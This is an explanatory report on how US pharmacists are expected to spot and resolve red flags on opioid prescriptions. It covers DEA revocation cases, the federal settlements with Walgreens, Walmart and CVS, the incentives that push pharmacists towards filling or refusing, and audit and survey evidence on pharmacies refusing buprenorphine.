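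The most striking evidence in DEA's *Jones Total Health Care Pharmacy, L.L.C., and SND Health Care, L.L.C* (2016) was the price of oxycodone. The pharmacy, also in Florida, charged $1,620 in cash for 180 tablets. A state inspector who had visited nearly 1,500 pharmacies in the area put the usual price at $250 at most. In 2012 the pharmacy made a gross profit of $316,942 on 769 controlled-substance prescriptions, or about $412 each. It filled nearly four times as many other prescriptions and made about $20 on each.

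The DEA treats prices like these as evidence of what the pharmacy knows. A patient with a valid prescription can take it elsewhere, so a pharmacy that charges several times the going rate is probably serving people who can't and charging them for the risk. The owner's expert said Florida pharmacists at the time were generally unaware of the concept of red flags. The administrative law judge did not believe her, because the agency's published decisions showed otherwise. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, denied the pharmacy's petition for review in 2018.

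The agency explained the red flags most fully in its 2021 decision on Gulf Med, a small independent pharmacy in Cape Coral, Florida. Investigators looked into Gulf Med because it was among the state's ten largest buyers of oxycodone, hydromorphone and hydrocodone. The case against it was based on the prescriptions of ten patients.

Several of them received an opioid together with a benzodiazepine, a sedative. The combination is suspicious as well as dangerous, as the testimony against Otuonye showed. Adding carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant, makes what pharmacists call the "trinity", which people who misuse drugs seek out. The DEA accepted that doctors may sometimes prescribe an opioid with a benzodiazepine, but it expected the pharmacist to find out why.

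Other prescriptions seemed illogical. Long-acting opioids last eight to twelve hours and short-acting ones two to four, so a doctor treating constant pain would normally supply most of the daily dose in long-acting form and add a little short-acting medication for bad spells. One Gulf Med patient received the reverse, with short-acting hydromorphone equivalent to 128 mg of morphine a day and only 30 mg a day of long-acting morphine. Another patient's doctor prescribed 2 mg tablets of the sedative alprazolam, which sell well on the street, with instructions to take half a tablet at a time, although pharmacies stock a 1 mg tablet.

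Paying cash, which here includes paying by card or cheque, is suspicious because it bypasses the insurer's computer, which may reject a claim if, for example, the patient has already filled the same prescription at another pharmacy. It is more suspicious when the patient has insurance and uses it for other drugs. One Gulf Med patient used insurance for her sedatives but paid cash for oxycodone. The DEA's investigator admitted that no regulation forbids pharmacies to accept cash, and that he had not checked whether the patients were insured.

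Gulf Med's prices were also high. The government's pharmacy expert, Tracey Schossow, testified that Florida pharmacies usually add 20 to 25% to what they pay for a drug. Gulf Med's records for one patient showed an acquisition cost of $43.19 and a price of $480. Schossow had phoned nearby pharmacies to ask what they charged, but the judge excluded those figures as hearsay from people the government had not identified in advance.

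The government failed to prove its allegation that three patients had travelled unusually far, between 40 and 50 miles. Those distances were for round trips from home to doctor to pharmacy and back, and the patients lived in Bokeelia, in an area where people often have to travel towards the city for shops and clinics. The judge accepted that long journeys can be a red flag but did not think round trips of 30 to 50 miles were abnormal there. The DEA's administrator, who makes the final decision, found it unnecessary to rule on the point. A 48-mile trip may look suspicious to someone who sees only the distance and doesn't know the area.

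### Resolving a doubt

Schossow emphasised that a pharmacist can still fill a prescription that raises a red flag. The pharmacist must notice the flag, try to resolve it and record the result, and must refuse only if the doubt remains. The pharmacy's expert, Daniel Buffington, preferred the term "yellow lights" because he thought "red flag" suggested a full stop.

Pharmacy software helps pharmacists notice red flags by warning of dangerous drug interactions, and pharmacists can also consult the monitoring database. But these systems don't pick up every red flag, and a pharmacist can often dismiss a warning with a click. According to Schossow, a pharmacy technician may not resolve a red flag or sign off on one.

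To resolve a red flag, the pharmacist has to answer the particular question it raises. Somebody had noted a check of the monitoring database on the back of one Gulf Med prescription. Schossow said such a check helps show whether a patient is collecting drugs from several doctors or pharmacies. But it couldn't explain why this patient needed the strongest oxycodone tablet on a fixed schedule instead of as needed.

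Suppose a pharmacist receives prescriptions for morphine and a benzodiazepine for the same patient. She finds nothing unusual in the monitoring database, then calls the doctor's office on a number she looked up herself. The doctor says the patient is dying of cancer and receives hospice care at home, and the hospice confirms it. The pharmacist now has a reason for the combination, confirmed by someone other than the prescriber.

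The experts also disagreed about what a pharmacist's default should be. Buffington said the presumption was to fill a prescription unless evidence showed a reason not to. The judge thought this reversed the duty, because the pharmacist has to confirm that each controlled-substance prescription is valid. In a busy pharmacy, the default probably determines what happens to a prescription when the doctor doesn't call back.

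### The missing note

Gulf Med lost its registration largely because investigators did not find notes in its files showing how pharmacists had resolved red flags. Schossow testified that a pharmacist should write down how they resolved a red flag so that the next pharmacist to see the patient would know. Clicking past a warning on a screen did not count. She conceded that the federal regulations she relied on do not specifically require such a note, and the DEA did not decide whether Florida's rules do. But it found, based on her testimony, that Florida pharmacists keep these notes in the usual course of professional practice.

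The government had no evidence that anyone at Gulf Med knew a prescription was illegitimate, so the DEA relied on inference. Investigators had served three subpoenas for any records of how the pharmacy had dealt with doubts about the prescriptions, and the pharmacy produced almost nothing relevant. The DEA inferred that no such records existed and, from their absence, that the pharmacists had not resolved the red flags. Because the red flags were so well known, it concluded that the pharmacists either knew the prescriptions had no legitimate purpose or had deliberately avoided finding out.

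The inference that no records existed is fairly safe, because Gulf Med was fighting for its registration and had every reason to produce helpful notes. Its pharmacist in charge testified that he had documented everything but couldn't point to the documents. Inferring that nobody resolved the doubts is riskier, because a pharmacist can phone a doctor and forget to record the call. In an earlier case, *Hills Pharmacy* (2016), the DEA declined to draw that inference when it had only the prescriptions, since the notes might have been elsewhere. At Gulf Med it also had patient profiles, dispensing logs and the responses to the subpoenas.

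Schossow had not spoken to the patients or their doctors, and she agreed that a pharmacist could have resolved every red flag she identified. The DEA did not think this mattered, because the pharmacy's duty was to resolve the flags at the time. The agency may therefore have counted some valid prescriptions against Gulf Med, which Willett's reading of the regulation would not have allowed.

The DEA took the same approach to another Florida pharmacy, Coconut Grove. Houck (2024), in *Pharmacists in Florida (and Elsewhere)*, reports that the agency revoked the pharmacy's registration for failing to resolve red flags and document the resolution. In a September 2024 case, a pharmacy argued that the hearing had not shown any diversion of drugs to illicit use. The DEA replied that the pharmacy had repeatedly dispensed dangerous combinations without first resolving blatant red flags. Failure to document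 the resolution matters less in a civil suit for penalties, as the Walmart ruling on documentation showed.

### An unwritten standard

David Brushwood, a pharmacist and lawyer who wrote about the Gulf Med decision for other pharmacists, complained that the DEA was enforcing a standard it had never set out. He pointed out that no DEA regulation mentions red flags or explains how to recognise or resolve one. Pharmacists learn what the agency expected only when it punishes somebody. The duty to document was worse, in his view, because the DEA had not said who must make the record, where, in how much detail or how long to keep it. He also argued that, in a science-based profession, missing notes should not count as evidence that a red flag went unresolved.

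Brushwood had testified for the two CVS stores a decade earlier, and the DEA had found Doering more persuasive, so he was not a neutral observer. But the lawyers Gilbert and Houck raised similar questions, even though they conceded that the number of red flags at Gulf Med may have justified revocation. They asked whether a pharmacist must now justify in writing every cash sale, or every drug combination for a known hospice patient, and whether 30 miles is a long way. If the answer is "sometimes", they wanted to know the criteria.

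The DEA has answered that its expectations are no secret. In *Jones* it said that decades of court and agency decisions had provided "ample guidance". In the Gulf Med case it noted that its published decisions from Florida had consistently required pharmacists to investigate suspicious circumstances, resolve them and document the resolution, whatever the circumstances were called and whether or not the DEA had updated its manual. It also repeated from a 1990 decision that pharmacists must use "common sense and professional judgment". That phrase suggests a reason not to write a list. A 48-mile drive doesn't have the same significance in Bokeelia as in a dense city, and a fixed limit would let dishonest customers know how far they could drive without raising suspicion.

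This is a reasonable defence of flexibility about what counts as suspicious. It is a weaker defence of flexibility about record-keeping, because a rule about where to write a note and how long to keep it wouldn't limit professional judgement. The DEA didn't always accept vagueness, either. When Buffington testified that reasonable pharmacists could disagree about what they had to document, the judge dismissed this as "hardly a workable standard".

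Pharmacists have some written guidance. The DEA's Pharmacist's Manual, an informal handbook, lists warning signs such as several people arriving at about the same time with similar prescriptions from one doctor. A 2015 consensus document from medical, pharmacy and industry groups gives warning signs for both doctors and pharmacists. Both documents mainly help with noticing problems, and neither is binding.

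Florida's pharmacy rules are binding and give more detail on how to resolve a red flag. A pharmacist must review the patient's record with every new prescription and refill, looking for overuse, duplicated treatment, drug interactions and signs of abuse. A pharmacist who finds a problem must take "appropriate steps", which include consulting the prescriber if necessary. Another Florida rule requires pharmacists to try to work with both the patient and the prescriber to establish whether a prescription is valid. The rules don't use the term "red flag", and the parties in the Gulf Med case disagreed about whether the rules require pharmacists to document how they resolved one.

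State rules can also limit the DEA's case. In a decision published in September 2022, the DEA considered only prescriptions dated on or after 16 September 2018, when a Texas pharmacy rule took effect (DEA, 2022). A pharmacist in that position could at least have looked up the rule beforehand.

### How many valid prescriptions a screen catches

Resolving red flags matters because most flagged prescriptions can be valid, even when the screen is right 90% of the time. To take invented figures, suppose pharmacies receive 10,000 prescriptions for controlled substances, of which 100 are invalid. A screen that flags 90% of the invalid prescriptions and 10% of the valid ones would flag 90 invalid and 990 valid prescriptions. Only one in twelve flagged prescriptions would be invalid, because valid prescriptions far outnumber invalid ones.

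If pharmacists refuse every prescription the screen flags, they turn away 990 valid ones to stop 90 invalid ones. Suppose instead that they look into each flagged prescription first, and clear 95% of the valid ones but also 20% of the invalid ones, perhaps because a corrupt doctor vouches for them.

| Policy | Valid prescriptions refused | Invalid prescriptions stopped | Invalid prescriptions filled |
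|---|---|---|---|
| Fill everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse everything flagged | 990 | 90 | 10 |
| Try to resolve each flag, then decide | about 50 | 72 | 28 |

The inquiries save about 940 patients from being refused, but they also lead pharmacists to fill 18 more invalid prescriptions. At ten minutes each, 1,080 inquiries would take pharmacists 180 hours. A pharmacist who worries about the pharmacy's registration may find it quicker and safer to refuse.

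The share of correct warnings also depends on how common invalid prescriptions are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 were invalid, the same screen would flag 900 invalid prescriptions and 900 valid ones, so half of its warnings would be correct. A pharmacy near a pill mill may see a similar rate of invalid prescriptions, so the same red flag can justify more suspicion there than in a town without a pill mill.

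Doering testified that suspicion grows with the number of red flags, and simple probability supports him up to a point. In the original example, the screen is nine times as likely to flag an invalid prescription as a valid one, so a flag multiplies the odds of invalidity by nine. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, a probability of one in twelve, as above. A second flag of the same quality would raise the probability to 45%, and a third to 88%.

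That calculation assumes that the flags are independent of one another among both valid and invalid prescriptions, but often they aren't. One of Gulf Med's patients testified that other pharmacies had rejected her before she went there. A patient who has been rejected may have to travel further and pay whatever the next pharmacy charges, and in *East Main Street* the DEA treated earlier refusals by other pharmacies as a red flag. One pharmacist's mistaken refusal can therefore give the next pharmacist several reasons to refuse.

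## Penalties for filling invalid prescriptions

A pharmacist who is unsure about a flagged prescription also has to consider the penalties for filling it if it turns out to be invalid. Several authorities can impose them. Some penalties apply to the pharmacist, and others only to the pharmacy or the company that owns it.

### Who can punish whom

The DEA can revoke a pharmacy's registration. It normally orders the pharmacy to explain why it should keep the registration, and the pharmacy can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. The agency's administrator then decides. If the DEA finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend the registration before any hearing, so the pharmacy can't dispense controlled drugs while it contests the case.

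Losing a registration hurts a small independent pharmacy like Gulf Med much more than a chain. CVS, which has more than 9,000 pharmacies, could still dispense controlled drugs at its other stores after the DEA revoked the registrations of its two Sanford stores in 2012. Revoking a pharmacy's registration also leaves the pharmacist's own licence intact.

State pharmacy boards license pharmacists and pharmacies, and can fine them, put them on probation or revoke their licences. Boards sometimes act over working conditions, and the Justice Department's *Consolidated Complaint in Intervention* (2024), its main filing against CVS, describes several examples. In February 2024, Ohio's board put one CVS store on indefinite probation for inadequate staffing. Later that year, CVS paid $1.25 million to resolve the board's claims of critical understaffing at 22 stores, eight of which went on probation.

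The Justice Department can sue for civil penalties under the Controlled Substances Act and count each invalid prescription as a separate violation. The Act set the maximum penalty at $25,000 per violation, and inflation adjustments have since more than tripled it. The case against CVS involved more than 9,500 prescriptions, so even at the original maximum, the penalties could have reached about $240 million.

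If Medicare or another federal programme paid for the drugs, the government can also sue under the False Claims Act for three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A case about CVS's Omnicare unit, which did not concern opioid red flags, shows how large the total can be. Fierce Healthcare's *CVS' Omnicare unit agrees to $440M settlement with DOJ* reports that a jury found in April 2025 that Omnicare had submitted more than 3.3 million fraudulent prescription claims and received $135.6 million in overpayments. A judge then ordered it to pay $948.8 million. Tripling the overpayments accounts for only about $407 million, so most of the rest presumably came from the per-claim penalties.

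The False Claims Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. This gives pharmacy employees a reason to report their employer.

Prison is the one penalty a company can't bear for its employee. Illegally distributing a Schedule II drug normally carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. Billing for an invalid prescription can lead to separate charges, and the healthcare fraud convictions of Otuonye, the Kansas pharmacist, remained in place after his distribution convictions were set aside. Iwas and Bobmanuel, who also faced criminal charges, owned their pharmacies. The defendants in the federal suits against Walgreens, Walmart and CVS were companies.

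### Walgreens, Walmart and CVS

The Justice Department sued Walgreens in January 2025 and settled in April. According to the department's *Walgreens Agrees to Pay Up to $350 Million*, the government alleged that the chain knowingly filled millions of invalid prescriptions between August 2012 and March 2023. Walgreens agreed to pay $300 million, an amount based on what it could afford, and another $50 million if it was sold, merged or transferred before the 2032 fiscal year. The private equity firm Sycamore Partners bought Walgreens in August 2025, which appears to meet that condition.

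Walgreens admitted no liability, but it accepted seven years of supervision by the DEA. It must train its pharmacy staff every year and verify that each pharmacy has enough staff to meet their legal obligations. It must also keep a system for blocking prescriptions from doctors it learns are writing illegitimate ones. Four whistleblower suits by former employees contributed to the case, and the employees will receive 17.25% of what the government recovers under the False Claims Act.

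The government settled its suit against Walmart for less, $50 million, in August 2026, and the two sides filed a joint dismissal. The government had lost two of its four counts in the 2024 ruling, which limited the breaches that carry civil penalties. The suit also didn't rely on the False Claims Act, which may partly explain the smaller sum. According to the DEA, Walmart agreed to set up a hotline for reports of illegal dispensing, monitor its pharmacies' dispensing patterns and evaluate suspicious prescribers.

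Walmart had long argued that the government was blaming it for regulators' own failures. It sued the government first, in 2020, complaining that nearly 70% of the doctors at issue still held active DEA registrations, according to Shepardson, Hosenball and Balsamo's *US sues Walmart for alleged role in fueling opioid crisis*. A judge dismissed that suit in early 2021. Walmart said it would appeal and objected to "inconsistent, conflicting and contradictory demands" from federal and state regulators, according to Claims Journal's *Walmart Lawsuit Against U.S. Over Opioids Is Dismissed* (2021).

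A doctor can be registered with the DEA and still sell prescriptions. The point about registrations is awkward for the DEA because it could have tried to revoke them, but it may need more evidence to end a doctor's practice than a pharmacist needs to refuse one order.

The CVS case began in October 2019, when Hillary Estright, a former employee, filed a whistleblower suit. The government took it over, and the court unsealed the government's complaint in December 2024. The Justice Department alleged that since October 2013 CVS had knowingly filled at least thousands of invalid prescriptions, including many from seven named doctors it knew were running pill mills.

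CVS asked the court in April 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. *CVS seeks dismissal of DOJ opioid lawsuit, citing lack of evidence* (Gavin, 2025) describes its lawyers' arguments. The lawyers said the government had listed thousands of prescriptions without identifying most of the doctors who wrote them, and so had not shown that the doctors acted unlawfully. They argued, as Walmart had, that only the knowledge of the pharmacist at the counter should count. They also pointed out that federal programmes had paid for the drugs and had more information about the patients than the pharmacies did, including the doctors' diagnoses.

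The first argument is strong if, as Willett held, the government must prove that each prescription was invalid when the doctor issued it. The argument about payment is weaker, because an agency can hold data that none of its staff has examined. CVS settled in October 2026, before a trial could test these arguments. It agreed to pay $315 million and to set up processes to monitor its pharmacies and evaluate suspect doctors, according to Claims Journal's *CVS Settles Justice Department Case Over Opioid Prescriptions for $315 Million* (2026). The company disputed the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

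CVS had settled similar allegations before. It paid $22 million over the two Sanford stores, according to DEA's *United States Reaches $22 Million Settlement Agreement With CVS For Unlawful Distribution* (2015). It then paid $450,000 in Rhode Island, where the government alleged that its stores had filled forged prescriptions with invalid DEA numbers. DEA's *Drug Diversion Claims Against CVS Health Corp. Resolved With $450,000 Civil Settlement* (2015) reports that CVS acknowledged its pharmacists' corresponding responsibility but denied wrongdoing. CVS later paid $8 million in a Maryland case (DEA, 2016). The later federal suit covered the period in which CVS signed all three settlements, so if its allegations are true, the payments did not stop CVS from filling invalid prescriptions.

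None of the three recent federal settlements includes a finding of liability, but other people have admitted some of the underlying facts. A Virginia doctor, for instance, pleaded guilty to illegal prescribing and admitted that the opioid prescriptions she wrote for one CVS customer had no legitimate medical purpose. The customer died of an overdose four days after last filling one. The doctor's admission establishes that those prescriptions were invalid, but not what the CVS pharmacists knew.

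### The Ohio verdict

Lake and Trumbull Counties in Ohio sued CVS, Walgreens, Walmart, Rite Aid and Giant Eagle, claiming that the chains' opioid dispensing had created a public nuisance. The chains argued that nuisance law didn't apply, but a federal judge let the case go ahead (WCBE, *Judge Rejects Pharmacies Motion To Dismiss Opioid Litigation*, 2020). Rite Aid and Giant Eagle settled. In November 2021 a jury found the other three liable, and in August 2022 the judge ordered them to pay the counties about $650 million over 15 years.

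The chains appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Ohio Supreme Court to interpret the state's law. In December 2024 the Ohio court held that the state's product liability statute had abolished this kind of nuisance claim, which removed the legal basis for the award. The court did not consider whether the pharmacists had done their jobs properly.

Florida hospitals have also failed to recover their costs from the chains. According to Bloomberg Law's *Walmart, Walgreens, CVS Shed Florida Hospitals' Opioid RICO Suit* (2026), a jury deadlocked on the hospitals' racketeering claims, and the judge then ruled that indirect harms to patients could not support the suit.

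### Time and information at the counter

The government's suits against Walgreens and CVS focused on how the companies ran their pharmacies. The government alleged that both pressed pharmacists to work too fast to check prescriptions and withheld information that would have helped them. The CVS complaint gives the most detail. The account below is the government's, and CVS disputes it.

CVS allegedly decided how long each task should take by timing pharmacists who already met its targets, without asking whether they were doing the legally required checks. It then used those times to set each store's staffing budget. If a store filled fewer prescriptions than expected, CVS cut its staff hours, which left the remaining staff busier.

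The pharmacy software added to the pressure. When a customer wanted a prescription within fifteen minutes, the order turned yellow on the screen as the deadline approached and red after it passed. CVS evaluated staff partly on how well they avoided the red warnings. Bonuses also depended on how many prescriptions a pharmacist filled. CVS nominally excluded controlled substances from that count after 2012, but a pharmacist who investigated an oxycodone prescription still had less time for the prescriptions that counted.

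Several supervisors acknowledged that pharmacists had no time to check the monitoring database. One district leader admitted that pharmacists ticked a box to record that they had phoned a prescriber when they hadn't. The DEA relies on notes in cases like Gulf Med's, but a rushed pharmacy may produce complete records of inquiries nobody made.

CVS's pharmacists also had little access to what their colleagues knew. If one refused a prescription, the patient could take it to another CVS, where the software gave no warning. The company left out a shared field for notes about prescribers because it feared that pharmacists would use the notes "to justify automatically refusing a prescription". It also told stores not to keep their own lists of blocked doctors.

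Howard Diamond, a family doctor who ran pain clinics in Texas, ranked second in the state in 2016 for doses of hydrocodone prescribed. Target's pharmacies had blocked his controlled-substance prescriptions, but CVS dropped the block when it took over those pharmacies, which left them free to fill his prescriptions again.

CVS's worry about automatic refusals had some basis. A doctor who sells prescriptions may also have patients in real pain, and one pharmacist's mistaken note could lead every store in the chain to refuse an honest doctor's prescriptions. But these risks are a better reason to add detail and a way to correct mistakes than to withhold the information altogether. Walmart's pharmacists reported their refusals to head office, but according to the DEA, a compliance director wrote in an email that "driving sales and patient awareness" was a far better use of managers' time than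 analysing the reports.

In 2018 CVS also tested a checklist that required pharmacists to record the diagnosis, any red flags and how they had resolved them before dispensing certain high-risk opioids. Many of the pharmacists who tried it saw its value, but CVS cancelled it after estimating that using it everywhere would add $11 million in labour costs.

The next year, CVS added an alert that required a call to the prescriber before a pharmacist could fill a "trinity" or an extremely high opioid dose. The alerts were overwhelming, so CVS made the call optional. Pharmacists then skipped it more than 80% of the time. The government treated the volume of alerts as evidence that enormous numbers of dangerous prescriptions were reaching pharmacists. It was probably right about the danger, but the number of alerts doesn't measure how many of the prescriptions were invalid. A pharmacist who skipped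 the call may have been ignoring signs of a pill mill or dismissing a warning about a cancer patient they already knew.

According to ABC News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle case over opioid prescriptions* (2026), CVS said it had "best-in-class" programmes to help pharmacists make good decisions. In 2024 it complained that the government was holding pharmacists to "vague, undefined, and ever-changing standards of practice". Its lawyers also accused the government of trying to "weaponize" a voluntary programme that CVS had set up to identify bad prescribers. The government was using what CVS had learned through the programme as evidence that CVS knew about the pill mills.

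This last complaint raises a difficulty, because making a company liable for what its compliance team knows encourages it to pass warnings on but also gives it a reason not to employ a team that might discover anything. The recent settlements partly deal with this by requiring all three chains to watch for suspect doctors. For now, those chains can't avoid knowledge by closing the programme, but other pharmacies have no such agreement.

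### Filling compared with refusing

The Controlled Substances Act penalises pharmacists for knowingly filling invalid prescriptions but not for refusing valid ones. A cautious pharmacist therefore has a reason to refuse a doubtful prescription even if it is probably valid.

In the previous section's invented figures, about one flagged prescription in twelve was invalid. Let *F* be the pharmacist's average loss from filling an invalid prescription, allowing for the good chance that nobody finds out, and let *R* be her loss from refusing a valid one. Her expected loss is *F*/12 if she fills a flagged prescription and 11*R*/12 if she refuses it. She does better to refuse whenever *F* is more than eleven times *R*, even though eleven of every twelve patients she turns away have valid prescriptions.

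Making inquiries helps, but a large enough penalty can still make refusal safer for the pharmacist. In the same example, inquiries cleared about 940 valid prescriptions and 18 invalid ones. The pharmacist would be safer refusing all of these if *F* were more than about 52 times *R*. The calculation leaves out the patient's pain, because *R* includes only the pharmacist's own losses from a refusal.

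For an employee of a busy chain, though, *R* may be larger. Refusals often draw complaints from customers and displease the store manager, and the inquiry beforehand takes time that the pharmacist may not have. The pharmacist faces these problems the same day, whereas the government usually sues years later, if at all, and may name only the company. An independent owner, who could lose the whole business, has more reason to refuse. Legal penalties and workplace pressures therefore favor opposite decisions, and a company can fill too many invalid prescriptions in some stores while refusing too many valid ones in others.

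CVS has been accused in the same federal court in Rhode Island of both filling invalid prescriptions and refusing valid ones. Edith Fuog, a breast cancer survivor with several painful conditions, sued the company in 2020 under the Americans with Disabilities Act. She alleged that its pharmacists had refused her opioid prescriptions nearly 30 times because the dose was too high. According to Pain News Network's *Class Action Lawsuit by Pain Patient Against CVS Moves Forward*, the judge rejected CVS's motion to dismiss. Refusing a prescription can therefore carry legal risk, but the risk comes from disability law rather than drug law, so a patient who sues has to show more than a valid prescription.

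### What enforcement records leave out

Investigators look for the worst cases, so their records are a poor guide to how often pharmacists make mistakes. Gulf Med came to the DEA's attention because it was one of Florida's largest buyers of opioids. CVS fills more than a billion prescriptions a year, and the roughly 9,500 at issue in its case were not a random sample. Estimating an error rate would require checking the validity of randomly chosen prescriptions, including ones that raised no suspicion.

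The records also contain almost no information about refusals, because a prosecutor looking for illegal dispensing has no reason to collect valid prescriptions that pharmacists refused to fill. Even if every allegation against the chains were true, it would still be unclear whether pharmacists across the country were too lenient or too strict.

The evidence about working conditions is less affected by this problem. A staffing formula or a system without a notes field affects every store that uses it, not just the ones investigators picked. The government still chose which emails and complaints to quote, but CVS's documents could confirm or refute many of the allegations about company policy.

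It is also hard to tell whether enforcement has reduced diversion of prescription drugs. Stempel noted in a Reuters report on the Walmart settlement that annual opioid deaths in the United States began falling after 2022. But the fall began before any of the three recent settlements, and illicitly made fentanyl was causing most of the deaths by then, so changes at pharmacies may have contributed little.

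Florida provides more relevant evidence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2014 that the state's rate of deaths involving oxycodone fell by about half between 2010 and 2012, when the DEA was acting against the Sanford stores. But in those years the state also restricted dispensing by doctors and started a prescription monitoring database, and police raided pain clinics. Together these measures probably reduced the supply of diverted oxycodone, but we can't tell from the figures how much penalising pharmacies contributed. Some customers may also have moved to other pharmacies or other drugs.

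## Refusals of legitimate prescriptions

Enforcement records leave out most refusals, so the evidence comes mainly from researchers who phone pharmacies and from patients' accounts. Much of it concerns the addiction medicine buprenorphine. A pharmacist may be wary of anyone who brings in a prescription for it, because the addiction that justifies the prescription is also a reason to worry about misuse.

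### What counts as over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate order. In a pharmacy, it occurs when a pharmacist could fill a valid prescription but chooses not to. A patient may leave without her buprenorphine for other reasons. The pharmacy may have run out, or her insurer may be withholding payment until her doctor completes a form. In neither case has the pharmacist refused the prescription. If her doctor sells prescriptions without examining anyone, the pharmacist is right to refuse hers because it isn't valid.

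A careful pharmacist can still refuse a legitimate prescription. A valid prescription may raise several red flags when the doctor isn't returning calls, and the DEA expects the pharmacist not to fill it while the doubt remains. The refusal is then reasonable, but a patient with a real illness goes without her medicine.

Over-refusal is harder to separate from lack of stock, because pharmacies decide what to order. A pharmacy that avoids judging buprenorphine prescriptions by never ordering the drug has in effect refused all of them in advance.

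### Calls to pharmacies

In the largest audit, Kazerouni, Irwin and colleagues (2021) phoned 921 pharmacies in 473 counties with above-average overdose rates, without revealing that they were researchers. They tried to reach one chain store and one independent pharmacy in each county. Of these pharmacies, 675 (73%) said they could dispense buprenorphine, 183 (20%) said they would not, and the other 63 wouldn't say over the phone.

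A quarter of the independent pharmacies refused the caller, compared with 15% of the chain stores. Independent owners may fear the DEA more because they could lose the whole business, or a small shop with few buprenorphine patients may not want to stock the drug for one more. Rastegar (2021) points out in *Many Pharmacies in US Counties With High Opioid Overdose Rates* that the audit did not assess the reasons for refusal, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Oregon State University describes a later analysis of 858 pharmacies from a telephone audit, which found restrictions more than twice as common in the counties with the most racial and economic segregation as in the most privileged ones.

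*Availability of medications for opioid use disorder in outpatient and inpatient pharmacies* (Syros, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) reports both whether pharmacies stocked buprenorphine and whether they would order it. In 2021, medical students phoned pharmacies in South Florida and said they worked for a doctor who was about to prescribe the drug. Of the 200 pharmacies that answered their questions, 76 had it in stock, and 68 of the other 124 would order it, typically within about two days. The remaining 56 pharmacies, or 28% of the sample, neither had the drug nor offered to get it. Counting every pharmacy without stock as a refusal would raise that figure to 62%.

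Researchers can also learn what worries pharmacists by varying the caller. In *Rural community pharmacist willingness to dispense Suboxone®*, Trull, Major and colleagues (2021) had three people phone the same 15 pharmacies in rural North Carolina about a common brand of buprenorphine. Twelve pharmacies would fill a prescription for an ordinary new patient without conditions. Ten would do so for a caller who had first asked about buying syringes, and only five for a caller who lived just across the state line. All six independent pharmacies accepted the ordinary new patient, but only one accepted the out-of-state caller without conditions.

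Four pharmacies told the out-of-state caller that the prescriber had to be in North Carolina, which neither state nor federal law requires. Three others said they would need to verify the prescription, which shouldn't count as over-refusing because verification is part of their corresponding responsibility. The researchers deliberately included some pharmacies with a reputation for refusing, so the percentages don't apply to rural pharmacies generally. The differences between callers are more informative because all three callers phoned the same pharmacies.

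One of the 15 pharmacists offered to order the drug for the new patient but told the caller who had asked about syringes that it was out of stock. The stock may have changed between calls, or the answer may have been a polite refusal. Calls can also make pharmacies look more willing than they are. The review *Providers’ Stigmas and the Effects on Patients with Opioid Use Disorder* describes patients whose pharmacist promised over the phone to fill a prescription and then refused when they arrived.

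These callers also had no prescription for the pharmacist to assess, so a flat refusal over the phone is a policy about a drug or a kind of patient. Corresponding responsibility instead requires pharmacists to judge whether a particular prescription is valid.

A recent audit in Fresno, California, found many such policies. In September 2025, Khan and Howard called all 95 pharmacies listed within ten miles of the city in the directory for Medi-Cal, the state's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The caller, who disclosed being a researcher, asked whether each pharmacy was accepting new Medi-Cal patients. *Prescription denied* (Khan and Howard, 2026) classified 46 of the 95 (48%) as refusing controlled substances to new patients. One pharmacy said it accepted Medi-Cal "just not for pain medication". Another cited a shortage rather than suspicion, saying it didn't have enough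 even for its existing patients.

The figure of 46 is probably too high. The caller couldn't reach any of the 22 CVS stores on the patient line, but 19 of them confirmed on a line for doctors that they were accepting new patients. Only nine listings are categorized as having long waits, automated blocks or similar obstacles, so at least ten of those 19 stores must be among the 46 "refusals". Even if all 22 CVS stores were removed from that count, 24 pharmacies would remain, a quarter of the directory.

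Dispensing records don't depend on what someone says over the phone. *Buprenorphine Dispensed by Pharmacies and Administered in Emergency Departments* (Guy, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted buprenorphine as available at a pharmacy if the pharmacy dispensed it at least once in every month it was open that year. By this measure, availability rose from about 65% of pharmacies in 2019 to 72% in urban counties and 80% in rural ones in 2025. The measure can miss refusals, because a pharmacy with one regular buprenorphine patient counts even if it turns away every new patient. It also counts buprenorphine as unavailable at pharmacies where nobody asks for it.

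### What patients report

Hendy, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacy Barriers to Receiving Buprenorphine Among Patients Undergoing Telemedicine Addiction Treatment*, surveyed people who already had prescriptions. They invited 1,800 patients of a telemedicine practice in five states, and 601 replied. In the previous year, 192 of them (32%) had gone without buprenorphine at some point because they couldn't get a prescription filled. Only 165 reported a problem filling one, so some patients must have answered the two questions inconsistently. Those 165 gave the following reasons, and could give more than one.

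| Problem at the pharmacy | Patients | Share of the 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to order the drug | 90 | 54.5% |
| Insurance | 37 | 22.4% |
| Hesitant about a telemedicine prescriber | 32 | 19.4% |
| Hesitant because the prescriber was not nearby | 15 | 9.1% |
| Said it could not order the drug | 15 | 9.1% |
| Did not carry the drug | 11 | 6.7% |
| Refused, or was not accepting new patients | 6 | 3.6% |

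Only six patients, 1% of everyone surveyed, reported an outright refusal or a pharmacy that wasn't accepting new patients. More patients said a pharmacist hesitated because the prescriber was far away or used telemedicine. This problem is the most closely connected with corresponding responsibility, because distance is a standard red flag. But a hesitant pharmacist may still fill the prescription, and 141 of the 165 patients who reported a problem eventually had it resolved.

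The survey probably understates refusals. More than 80% of the patients had been in treatment for at least six months, and anyone who gave up after a pharmacy turned them away was unlikely to be among the practice's patients. Pharmacy staff may also have presented some refusals as stock problems. Thirty-two of the 601 patients felt that staff had lied to them on their most recent visit about matters such as cost, stock or waiting time.

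Patients in pain report far more trouble, but the evidence is weaker. Pain News Network's *How Do We Decide Which Drugs Are Bad* describes the site's online survey of more than 2,800 pain patients. Nine in ten reported delays or problems filling an opioid prescription in the previous year, and nearly 20% couldn't get their medication even after contacting several pharmacies. People who had struggled were more likely to take part, and the results don't distinguish pharmacists who were unwilling to fill a prescription from those who were unable to.

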